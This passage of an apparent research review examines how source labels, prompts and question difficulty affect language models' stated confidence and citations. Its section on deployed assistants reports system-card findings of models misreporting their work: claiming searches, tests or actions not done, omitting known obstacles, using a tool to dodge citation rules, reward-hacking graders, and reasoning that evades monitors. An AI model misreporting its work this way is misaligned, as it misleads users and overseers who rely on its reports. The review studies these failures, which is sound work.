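The study also measured changes in the probability of the correct answer, in bits, where losing one bit halves the probability. A correct claim added about 2 bits on average. On CommonsenseQA, a wrong one removed 7.3 bits, enough to lower a probability from 80% to about 0.5%. Li and colleagues averaged over user and document claims, so these figures show that claims strongly affect token probability, but not how much of that effect depends on the label.

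Tone is hard to hold fixed in such experiments. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a series of prompts that runs from "One source suggests the answer might be X" to "According to the verified source, it is X." As the source gains authority, the sentence also loses its hedge. A closer comparison in the paper attributes a wrong answer either to a verified expert source or to a user who claims expertise and is "pretty sure", so only the user's version is hedged. The paper therefore includes a version in which both speakers make the same statement and only the description of the speaker changes. An experiment on search results and memory also needs to keep the statement the same and change only its stated source.

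### Should a model respond to the label?

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, count it as a failure when a model responds too little to a source's name. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news site had given an answer, which was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked again. They used 132 sites, each with a reliability score that combined several existing ratings.

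The models moved almost as far toward unreliable sites as toward reliable ones. The rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06 in every model, and newer and larger models did no better. The overall correlation was slightly higher for a site's popularity (0.07) than for its reliability (0.03).

The models did have some information about the sites. When they were asked to rate a site before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The size of the change then had a correlation of 0.46 with their ratings, but only 0.089 with the published scores. Asking for the rating made the models use it more, though far from consistently.

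Ashkinaze and colleagues also told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that they had searched the web and verified what the site reported, or showed them the claim as a retrieved snippet. Neither wording made the models more responsive to the sites' reliability. The search label could still have made the models trust every site more, since that would leave the correlation with reliability unchanged.

Some other label experiments have found little effect on confidence. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and models judged whether comments contained a logical fallacy, with different labels for who or what had written them. The label had no statistically significant overall effect on the models' confidence. The effect size was below 0.01 for the label and 0.26 for which model was answering.

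Source labels can have large effects on judgments other than confidence. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement without a source and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that such a person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. If that explanation reflects how it produced the rating, the label changed what the model was rating, from whether the statement was right to whether the speaker would plausibly make it. Researchers measuring confidence should check that the model is still rating the answer when a label is added.

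A label should affect a model's confidence only as far as it predicts accuracy, so one model can be at fault for ignoring a label and another for responding to one. Ordinarily, a claim from a careful newspaper is more likely to be true than one from a hoax site. But Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned true and false values to sites independently of reliability, so a model in their experiment would have gained nothing by trusting the better sites more.

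*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses a similar design to compare the influence of human experts and other models. Its sources agree with the correct answer at random, which separates the effect of a source's description from the source's actual reliability. According to the paper, this measures sensitivity to framing and doesn't show whether a model can learn which sources deserve trust.

### Suggestibility where the model knows little

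A label or a claim should influence a model more when the model knows little about the subject. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (ICLR 2026) proposes that this explains much of models' overconfidence, since merely seeing an unfamiliar claim can raise a model's confidence in it. The paper reports that models are more suggestible on claims where their accuracy is lower.

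Its remedy is to have the model generate competing answers, called *distractors*, and state its confidence in each one separately. In simplified form, it then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

$$c_{\text{adjusted}}(a)=\frac{c(a)}{c(a)+\sum_i c(d_i)}$$

Here $a$ is the answer and each $d_i$ is a distractor. Suppose a model gives "Idaho" 80% on the rodeo question but also gives "Texas" 70% and "Wyoming" 50%. Its adjusted confidence in "Idaho" is $80/200$, or 40%. If it gives "Paris" 98% as the capital of France and two other cities 1% each, its confidence in "Paris" stays at 98%. The full method also uses how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. With 10 runs, it outperformed a method that used only the agreement among 100 samples.

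The totals of up to 315% in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit this account, since the options can't all be likely. Kim and Kang's results also fit it. Their models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. Both answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. But the models didn't give high confidence to every supplied answer, since the average was 18% when the answer belonged to a different question.

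The working report *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (jbarnes850) offers further evidence, though it measures changes of answer instead of stated confidence. In its experiments, models received valid or invalid critiques of their answers. After an invalid critique, Qwen3.5 9B abandoned a correct answer 51% of the time when the answer's token probability was below the median, and 22% of the time when it was above. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so more than 80% of the time in both cases.

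The same report then added a sentence about a panel of reviewers and left the critique unchanged. When a 5–2 majority recommended the wrong action, Qwen3.5 9B could no longer distinguish valid critiques from invalid ones. Its $d'$, the discrimination measure from the word-pair test, fell from 1.53 to −0.10. The larger Qwen3.6 35B-A3B fell from 1.22 to 0.33, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B from 1.48 to 0.60. With a 4–3 majority, the two Qwen models kept about half of their original $d'$ or slightly less.

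The models weren't necessarily irrational to give the panel some weight, because following a majority of reviewers is often sensible. But Qwen3.5 9B could read the critique and judge it well without the panel, and a label shouldn't stop a model from using evidence it can read.

In experiments on provenance, an average over easy questions could hide a large label effect, so researchers should group questions by how often the model answers them correctly unaided and report the effect for each group.

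### How the request changes the confidence

The way researchers ask for confidence can also change the results in ways that look like an effect of the source. To study this, Kim and Kang kept the question, the model's answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied the text before the answer when they measured token probability. They tested all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

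The same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.732 when it was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher using only the question would usually conclude that stated confidence identifies correct answers better than token probability does, and one using the original prompt would often conclude the opposite.

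The better measure changed by a clear statistical margin in 8 of the 20 combinations when judged by ECE, and also in 8 when judged by AUROC. This may partly explain why earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probability disagreed.

Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token probability to about 0.72 even though the instruction didn't mention confidence. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference.

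An experiment that compares memory with documents can easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the source. If one prompt asks "What is your best guess?" and the other asks the model to answer from the passage, the instructions alone may change the confidence scores. A confidence cut-off that suits one prompt may also fail with the other. Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt, the exact answer being rated, the rule for judging it correct, and both ECE and a ranking measure such as AUROC.

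### Confidence that follows the difficulty of the question

Even when the prompt is the same, a model's confidence may reveal little about that model in particular. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For one benchmark, SQuAD, they removed the Wikipedia passages and asked each model whether it could answer without them, in effect asking whether it knew the answer from memory.

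They then compared the models in pairs. If one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first should have been more likely to get it right. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the more confident model always does better and 0 when there is no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Among models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared.

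Another mathematics set, with an average of 0.072, seemed to be an exception. On that set, reasoning models often solved the problem when they were supposed to judge whether they could. Their confidence came from having tried, so it wasn't evidence that they knew their abilities in advance.

The models largely agreed about which factual questions looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer them. On SQuAD, this shared judgment had a correlation of 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for the models. But the correlation was only 0.23 on questions where the models disagreed about whether they could answer and also differed in whether they did. The average judgment of all 20 models usually predicted a model's accuracy better than that model's own judgments did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 using the group's average and 0.622 using the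 model's own judgments.

Moran and Whiting asked only for yes or no, so asking for a percentage might reveal differences they missed. Still, their results make the difficulty of the question a plausible alternative explanation for differences in stated confidence. Users tend to get documents for questions that need them, and those questions differ from the ones a model answers from memory. To show that the source matters, an experiment has to compare confidence on the same questions, answered with documents and from memory.

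### Do hedges match uncertainty?

The models in that study also wrote out their reasoning before saying yes or no. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict correct answers from features of the question and the reasoning, including hedges such as "maybe", words such as "wait" and "stuck", and the length of the text. They compared the classifier with the share of yes answers one model gave when it judged each question 20 times. The table gives AUROC.

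| Questions and model | Model's own judgments | Classifier, question only | Classifier, question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

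On the first three sets, the wording of the reasoning contained information about accuracy that the final yes or no did not. On LegalBench, more than half of the classifier's advantage came from the question alone. The classifier also learned from examples of right and wrong answers, and hedges were only one of its features, so the table doesn't show how well hedges alone would predict accuracy.

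Whether hedges predict accuracy is also a separate question from whether they match the model's internal uncertainty. A model can be sure of a false answer and write it without a hedge, so the prose matches its internal state but misleads the reader. It can also be unsure of a correct answer and write it just as firmly. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the hedges, the model's internal uncertainty and the accuracy of the same answers.

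Hedges may be especially sensitive to labels. In the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving an MMLU answer between turns changed confidence by 27 points when it was expressed in phrases and by 18 points when it was expressed as a percentage. Some of that difference may come from converting the phrases to evenly spaced numbers. But if hedges in ordinary prose behave the same way, they could be a poorer guide than numbers to what a model knows.

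### A two-by-two test

A small experiment could separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the label on its source. Each question would appear in four prompts, which pair either a passage containing the answer or an irrelevant passage of the same length with the heading "web search result" or "notes you wrote earlier". The model would state its answer and its confidence in each prompt. The results in the table are invented.

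| Passage | Confidence, "web search result" | Confidence, "notes you wrote earlier" | Accuracy under either heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 90% | 84% | 88% |
| Irrelevant | 82% | 62% | 60% |

To find the effect of the evidence, we average over the headings:

$$\frac{90+84}{2}-\frac{82+62}{2}=87-72=15$$

Confidence rises by 15 points when the passage contains the answer, but accuracy rises by 28, so the model responds to the evidence about half as much as it should. To find the effect of the label, we average over the passages:

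$$\frac{90+82}{2}-\frac{84+62}{2}=86-73=13$$

The search heading raises the model's confidence by 13 points but doesn't change its accuracy. A researcher who compared only the search result containing the answer (90% confidence) with the irrelevant notes (62%) would see a 28-point difference, the same as the difference in accuracy. The model would seem perfectly sensitive to the evidence because the heading's effect made up for its weak response to the evidence itself.

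The averages also don't show how much the effect depends on the passage. The search heading raises confidence by 6 points when the passage contains the answer and by 20 when it doesn't. Under the notes heading, confidence is within 4 points of accuracy for both passages. The serious error occurs after an irrelevant search result, when confidence is 82% but only 60% of the answers are right.

The label effect counts as an error only because accuracy is the same under both headings. If accuracy averaged 80% under the search heading and 67% under the notes heading, a 13-point difference in confidence would be warranted. This could happen even with identical passages, because a model might extract information more accurately from a passage labeled as a search result, or base its answer on it more often. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy separately for each heading, using enough questions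 to get a precise estimate. An accuracy of 60% measured on 400 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

A model may also have learned that search results are generally more reliable than notes. The label then suggests how likely the passage is to be true, which could justify some extra confidence when the passage contains an answer but not when it is irrelevant.

The passage and the question should appear in the same order in all four prompts, or each prompt should use both orders equally often. Each prompt should start a new conversation, because the model's earlier answers could affect later ones. The headings should all have the same number of tokens, and so should the passages, because added text can raise confidence by itself. The request for confidence should be identical in all four prompts. Researchers should repeat the test with confidence stated as percentages,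 fixed phrases and ordinary prose to see whether the label effect depends on the format.

The headings in this example differ in both type of source and author, since one names a search and the other names the model as the author. If a model favors its own work, the word "you" could raise confidence in the notes and hide part of the effect of the search label. Adding the heading "notes the user wrote earlier" would help separate the two differences. A neutral heading such as "text" would show whether the search label raises confidence or the notes label lowers it.

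Finally, a heading may change the answer as well as the confidence. To isolate the effect on confidence, researchers can compare cases where the model gives the same answer to the same passage under both headings. Accuracy is then identical, so any consistent difference in confidence is due to the heading. They shouldn't require the same answer across all four prompts, because that would exclude every question on which the passage corrected the model's answer. They should also report results for all questions, since the model may be most suggestible on those where the heading changes its answer.

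## Observations of assistants in use

In the wording experiments, researchers wrote the whole prompt, so they knew what had changed. The company behind a commercial assistant writes the hidden instructions and runs the searches, and the user sees little more than an answer and perhaps some links. Much of what outsiders know about these products comes from *system cards*, documents in which developers describe how they tested a model before releasing it.

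The tests most relevant to provenance use broken tools. If an assistant can't search but answers anyway, the answer comes from training or from a guess. A user who expected a search will probably assume the answer came from the web unless the assistant mentions the failure, so staying silent misleads the user about the source even when the answer is right.

### Broken tools and missing images

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, and that earlier models made up information when a tool was unreliable. It attributed this partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model can earn a high reward by sounding sure enough to fool an imperfect grader, even when its own reasoning shows doubt.

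To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. In some tasks, the browsing tool was switched off or returned error codes. In others, the user asked about an image that wasn't there. OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on similar tasks by measuring the share of each model's responses that it classed as deceptive.

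| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |

The missing-image test is the clearest of these, because no document or picture could have supplied the answer. OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. In most cases, o3 responded as though it had seen the chart.

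These gains may not extend far beyond the situations GPT-5 trained on. On AbstentionBench, which includes many kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 recognized 53% of the cases where it should have declined to answer, compared with 44% for o3. The improvement was much larger for broken tools and missing images, which OpenAI had simulated in training.

GPT-5 was also much better at detecting missing tools than gaps in its knowledge. The same system card gives results without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers, presumably mostly refusals.

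| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning version | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The small GPT-5 model answered about as many questions correctly as o4-mini but declined about half the questions, which removed most of its wrong answers. The larger GPT-5 model rarely declined, though it answered two in five questions wrong. These figures don't show whether it hedged any of those wrong answers.

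### A simpler test on newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test of the same problem. The model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At launch in early September, OpenAI reported only that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

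Later that month, OpenAI added results with actual rates. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8% of cases and Astra in 1.6%, a ratio of about 49, compared with 10 at launch. OpenAI had "slightly updated" the test since launch, which may explain part of the change, but when one rate is close to zero, a small change in it also changes the ratio a lot. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about the same at launch, Astra's would have been nearly 8%.

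Astra did slightly worse when OpenAI gave it a deadline and a simulated clock, in tests for a product that works over long periods. It failed between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time, depending on whether the deadline was minutes, hours or a year away. Without the number of trials, it's hard to know whether the difference from 1.6% is real. Either way, Astra almost always admitted that it couldn't search.

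GPT-5's 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8% come from tests that counted different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's models got much worse before improving again. The earlier test counted deceptive responses, while the later one counts any final message that leaves out the failure. A model that answers correctly from memory and never claims to have searched would fail the later test but might well have passed the earlier one.

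OpenAI also ran the later test without the standard instructions that it includes in its own products to discourage this behavior, so users of those products may see fewer failures. Instructions can make a large difference. In a separate test of office work on a computer, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut its rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

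The broken-search test doesn't measure confidence. An assistant could pass it by writing "I couldn't search" and then stating a half-remembered answer with complete certainty. GPT-5.6 Sol might well do this. In Sánchez's audit, its confidence hardly fell when the documents became harder to search, although the search tool still worked.

### Claims about completed work

An assistant can also misreport its sources by claiming a check it never made. "I ran the tests and they pass" gives a user more reason to trust code than "this should work", and the user may have no record of what ran. OpenAI's coding test counts such false claims in a model's final response, including claims about completed actions, tool access, verification and ongoing background work.

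At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In the updated version of the test, it made them nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a sister model to Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such claims, so the test's rates don't measure how often users encounter them.

Later models have not continued the improvement. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the model's communication with users about completed work as one reason for the decision.

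The problem then partly returned in a model that OpenAI did release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". A passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both GPT-6.2 models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Omitting a known obstacle, such as an error message the model noticed, gives the user a misleading account of the evidence, which is different from being mistaken about the evidence because the model missed the message.

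### What monitoring of real conversations shows

Tests with broken tools are deliberately difficult. To estimate how often such problems occur in ordinary use, OpenAI used an automated monitor to check the reasoning of o3 and a near-final version of GPT-5 in conversations representative of ChatGPT use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

On a separate set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. The first figure can't simply be carried over to ordinary use, because it depends on how common deception is in the set. Let $f$ be the share of responses flagged, $r$ the share of deceptive responses that the monitor catches, and $a$ the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. The true rate of deception $m$ is then

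$$m=\frac{f-a}{r-a}$$

OpenAI doesn't give the false-alarm rate, $a$. If it were 1%, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5. About 80% of the flags on o3 would be correct, close to the reported figure, compared with about 53% of those on GPT-5. The flagged rates would then understate the improvement, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the total is small.

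The monitor can catch only what appears in the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a post-rationalised citation that the reasoning didn't mention. The percentages also combine serious deception with fairly minor cases.

A later study of OpenAI employees' coding tasks includes a category closer to stated confidence, "concealed uncertainty". OpenAI reran 50,319 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol and looked for misbehavior. The share of tasks with a lower-severity flag fell from 19.67% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.80% with GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI lists concealed uncertainty among the categories that fell most. This is encouraging, but the percentages also cover problems such as ignored instructions and don't show how often either model concealed its uncertainty.

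GPT-6 Sol's reasoning also showed signs of recognizing a test in 4.76% of the reruns, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.56%, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Recognizing a test may lead a model to report its work more carefully. When OpenAI excluded tasks where any of the models it compared showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags. The check did not cover lower-severity flags.

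Monitoring of this kind may become less useful as models gain control over what they write in their reasoning. Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, among reasoning passages of similar length. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned William Clark anyway. Astra's reasoning described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, but Astra still answered correctly.

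The example shows that a correct answer can come with reasoning that contains no trace of its source. Astra's reasoning was only about the desk and didn't mention a document, a memory or a guess. But Astra was following an instruction, so the example doesn't show that it normally hides how it reaches an answer.

### When the rules require a citation

Developers use rules to try to directly influence how their models express confidence and report sources. OpenAI trains its models on examples of how to apply its Model Spec, the published principles for their behavior. It also gives them instructions in its products, and GPT-5's instructions in ChatGPT required it to cite sources.

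The monitor flagged GPT-5 more often than o3 for deciding not to cite sources despite that requirement, the only category of deception in which GPT-5 did worse. But OpenAI points out that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Leaving out the citation may then have been more honest, as Wallat and colleagues suggest for answers from memory. A rule that always requires a citation gives the model a reason to find one after it has already produced the answer.

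OpenAI has since tested for a deceptive behavior that its GPT-5.4 Thinking system card calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The name suggests that the model called the tool to get around a requirement to cite sources, not because it needed a calculation. If so, a record that an assistant used a tool is weak evidence that the tool contributed to the answer.

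The remedy would be a rule that depends on the source. An assistant that found a fact on a web page should cite the page, and one that recalled it from training should be allowed to say so. This rule is harder to enforce than "always cite", because whoever checks the answer needs to know where it came from.

### Sources that exist but don't help

A model can also cite a real publication that adds little to the argument. Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on demanding scientific scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes frequent lapses of judgment, such as citing only superficially relevant literature and overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was.

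Anthropic concluded that the model was good at supporting literature reviews but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This is an expert judgment, not a calibration error computed from stated probabilities. It still concerns provenance, because calling an idea new means claiming that it doesn't come from earlier work. Checking only whether the cited papers exist would not reveal this problem.

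Even so, 13 of the 16 participants in the virus scenario thought they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from these exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. People who can't do a task alone are also poorly placed to notice when an assistant overstates the importance of a source.

### What an outside audit can establish

People outside the company that makes an assistant can test its attributions when they know the right source. An auditor might paste in passages from news articles and ask for the publisher, headline and link. The share of wrong answers alone doesn't measure how badly the errors would mislead a reader.

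In an invented example, two assistants each try to identify the source of 200 passages. Both get 120 right and 80 wrong, and both hedge 12 of their right answers. They differ only in how often they hedge the wrong ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 60 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 12 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 108 of 128 (84%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |

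Assistants A and B are both wrong 40% of the time, but a reader who double-checks every hedged answer would catch 60 of A's errors and only 8 of B's. B hedges 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so its hedges don't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. An auditor has to count hedges on right answers too, because an assistant that hedged everything would hedge all its errors without helping anyone find them.

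Even a careful audit of this kind doesn't show where an answer came from. If the assistant names the wrong newspaper, it may have found a copy of the article on another site, remembered a similar story, or guessed from the writing style. These faults need different remedies, but the auditor sees the same wrong name in each case. A correct link may also be post-rationalised, meaning that the assistant chose it to fit an answer it already had. Checking for this would involve editing the search results, which an auditor of a live search product usually can't do.

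The company that makes an assistant can inspect its searches, hidden instructions and reasoning, but the company is then judging its own product. It also chooses which tests to publish and in what form. When OpenAI launched Astra, for example, it published only a ratio for the broken-search test.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure environment on site. With that access, an assessor could repeat the broken-search test with the product's own instructions in place, record the model's stated confidence as well as whether it reports the failure, and compare both with its responses when the search works.

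## Experiments that train a model to state its sources and its certainty

A rule that lets an assistant cite its own memory is useful only if the assistant cites it at the right times. The training methods covered so far don't teach this. Calibration rewards for search agents and training on bad passages both changed stated confidence without requiring the model to name a source, and rewarding correct answers left citations about as unfaithful as before. Other researchers have trained models directly to cite their memory or to judge how certain they are.

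### Citing both documents and memory

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* sets a task in which a model must give a reference for every statement in its answer. For each reference, the model either quotes one of five supplied documents exactly or writes a short passage from memory and adds a confidence score. On the rodeo question, a model without the article might write that the hall of fame is in Idaho, mark this as its own knowledge and add a score of 0.4. The model should refuse to answer only if neither the documents nor its memory contains the answer.

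The paper's training method, Intralign, has four steps:

1. The model being trained writes several passages about each question from memory. The share that contain the right answer becomes the confidence score it should learn to state. If 4 of 10 passages name Idaho, the score is 0.4.
2. GPT-4o receives the question, the documents, the remembered passages with their score, and the right answer. It reviews the documents and the passages, with hedges that match the score, and then answers. Its instructions are to pretend that it recalled the passages itself and can't see the right answer.
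3. The model being trained writes its own references and answer from that review. The researchers discard wrong answers and unsupported citations, then keep the response with the most convincing and concise references.
4. They fine-tune the model on about 1,000 of these examples. Confidence scores and citation markers take up few tokens, so the training gives them extra weight.

Only the remembered passages carry a confidence score, so the model learns to express doubt about its memory but never about a document, even when the document is wrong.

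### Results with the answer in either source or both

The researchers grouped the test questions by where the answer was available. They counted a model as knowing an answer if at least one of its remembered passages or direct answers was right, which is a generous standard. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the answers, the share of statements that their citations supported, and the ECE of the scores on remembered passages. The prompted models received instructions and, in most cases, two worked examples.

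| Model | Documents and memory | Documents only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 63%, 57%, 0.12 | 48%, 44%, 0.13 | 49%, 48%, 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76%, 64%, 0.10 | 69%, 52%, 0.11 | 62%, 60%, 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 73%, 60%, 0.13 | 63%, 41%, 0.10 | 57%, 52%, 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 86%, 79%, 0.10 | 71%, 60%, 0.13 | 76%, 76%, 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 85%, 51%, 0.15 | 77%, 42%, 0.18 | 73%, 42%, 0.13 |
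| o1-mini, prompted | 71%, 52%, 0.13 | 52%, 39%, 0.15 | 63%, 45%, 0.13 |

Training clearly improved accuracy and citations but did much less for calibration. ECE fell by 0.02 or 0.03 in five of the six comparisons and rose by 0.03 in the other, and several of these changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Asking the untrained 8B model to review its sources before writing references and an answer lowered ECE more, from between 0.17 and 0.20 to 0.12 or 0.13.

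The last two models in the table reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about five times as much text as the trained 70B model and was about as accurate, but its citations supported far fewer of its statements. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't produce good citations by itself. However, the comparison favors the trained models, because they had learned the format from 1,000 examples. Both reasoning models are also old now.

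In a fourth condition, neither the documents nor the model's memory contained the answer, so the model should always have refused. Training raised the refusal rate from about 7% to only 29% for the 8B model and from 6% to 28% for the 70B model.

### Whether the training rewards a true source

Intralign mostly rewards references that look right. GPT-4o was instructed to cite memory only when the documents were insufficient, so when both sources contain the answer, the training examples cite the document, whichever source the model would actually have used. This policy is sensible for readers who want something to check, but it can teach post-rationalisation. In a separate analysis, the 8B model favored citing documents both when it knew nothing about a subject and when it knew the subject well enough to answer from memory.

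The choice among responses in the third step has a similar problem. A reference counts as convincing if it is objective, coherent and detailed enough not to raise doubts in a reader, and it can meet these criteria even if the model didn't use it.

The researchers found models passing off documents as memory. On questions that a model had failed to answer unaided, they measured how often its supposedly remembered passages contained the right answer, which presumably came from the documents. For the 8B model, the share fell from 14.3% with prompting to 5.4% after training, but for the 70B model it fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%. Some of these passages may have been real memories that the earlier sampling missed. The researchers call the behavior dishonest but chose not to penalize it because a well-written paraphrase may help the user more, though a user who wants to know where the answer came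 from would disagree.

The training and test questions came from the same three collections, so the main results don't show how well the skill transfers. In one further test, GPT-4o rewrote the documents in the style of Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-8B's citations then supported far fewer of its statements, and it refused more often even when a document contained the answer.

### Naming the training document

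A passage marked "own knowledge" gives a reader no source to look up. In *CITE PRETRAIN*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to name the training document that contains a recalled fact, without searching when they answer.

The first stage continues the model's ordinary training on a collection of documents with unique titles. The simplest version, *passive indexing*, adds each document's title to the end of its text and relies on the model to learn which facts go with which title. *Active indexing* adds questions and answers that another model wrote from the documents. Some give the title and ask for a fact, while others ask for facts from several documents and require the titles in the answer. These questions and answers added 2.75 billion tokens to a collection of 390 million.

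The second stage fine-tunes the model to answer questions with citations. The model can cite only titles in the collection, so it can't invent a source. It can still cite the wrong title, which will look as credible as the right one.

Huang and colleagues measured *citation precision*, the share of citations that are right, and *citation recall*, whether each claim has enough support. A citation in a long answer is right if the document supports the claim, but a citation in a short answer must name the specific document used to write the question. The table gives precision.

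| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, second stage only | With passive indexing | With active indexing | GPT-4.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (Wikipedia) | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| ELI5 (web pages) | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| SciQAG (scientific papers) | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| RepliQA (invented documents) | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

Active indexing worked far better than simply attaching titles, and larger models did better still, with Qwen2.5-14B reaching 30.8% on RepliQA. GPT-4.1's scores of zero are weak evidence about its memory, because it had to produce exact titles without being limited to the list, and another model had invented many of the web page titles. Even with active indexing, about seven in ten of the 7B model's citations were wrong, and the model didn't state its confidence in them, so a reader couldn't tell which to trust.

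### How far a title shows the true origin

The Wikipedia results are the weakest evidence that a model remembers its source. A Wikipedia title is usually the name of a person or thing, so a model can answer a question about Heath Ledger and cite "Heath Ledger" without remembering the page. This probably explains much of the 20% precision without indexing. Many of these facts also appeared elsewhere in the model's original training data, and any page that supports the claim counts as a correct citation. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, the score measures whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful.

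RepliQA is a better test because its documents, written after the model's original training ended, describe invented people and events. If the model knows a fact from one of these documents, it must have learned it during the experiment, either from the document itself or from the added questions and answers, which came from the document.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model was guessing titles from the subject of the question. For a version trained on RepliQA alone, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely their meaning matched each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. The model's precision was 55.9% when the correct title was among the closest matches. It fell to 40.0% when the correct title was hardest to guess, ranking 761st on average. Guessing therefore helped, but the model had also learned real links between facts and titles.

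However, a model can link a fact to a title without having a record of how it produced its answer. In another test, the model was given a question and an answer and had to name the document they came from. It was right 54.2% of the time when the answer was its own and 66.4% when the researchers supplied the correct answer. The supplied answers had the advantage of always being correct, but the model's ability to find sources for answers it didn't write suggests that it matches facts to documents without examining how it produced an answer.

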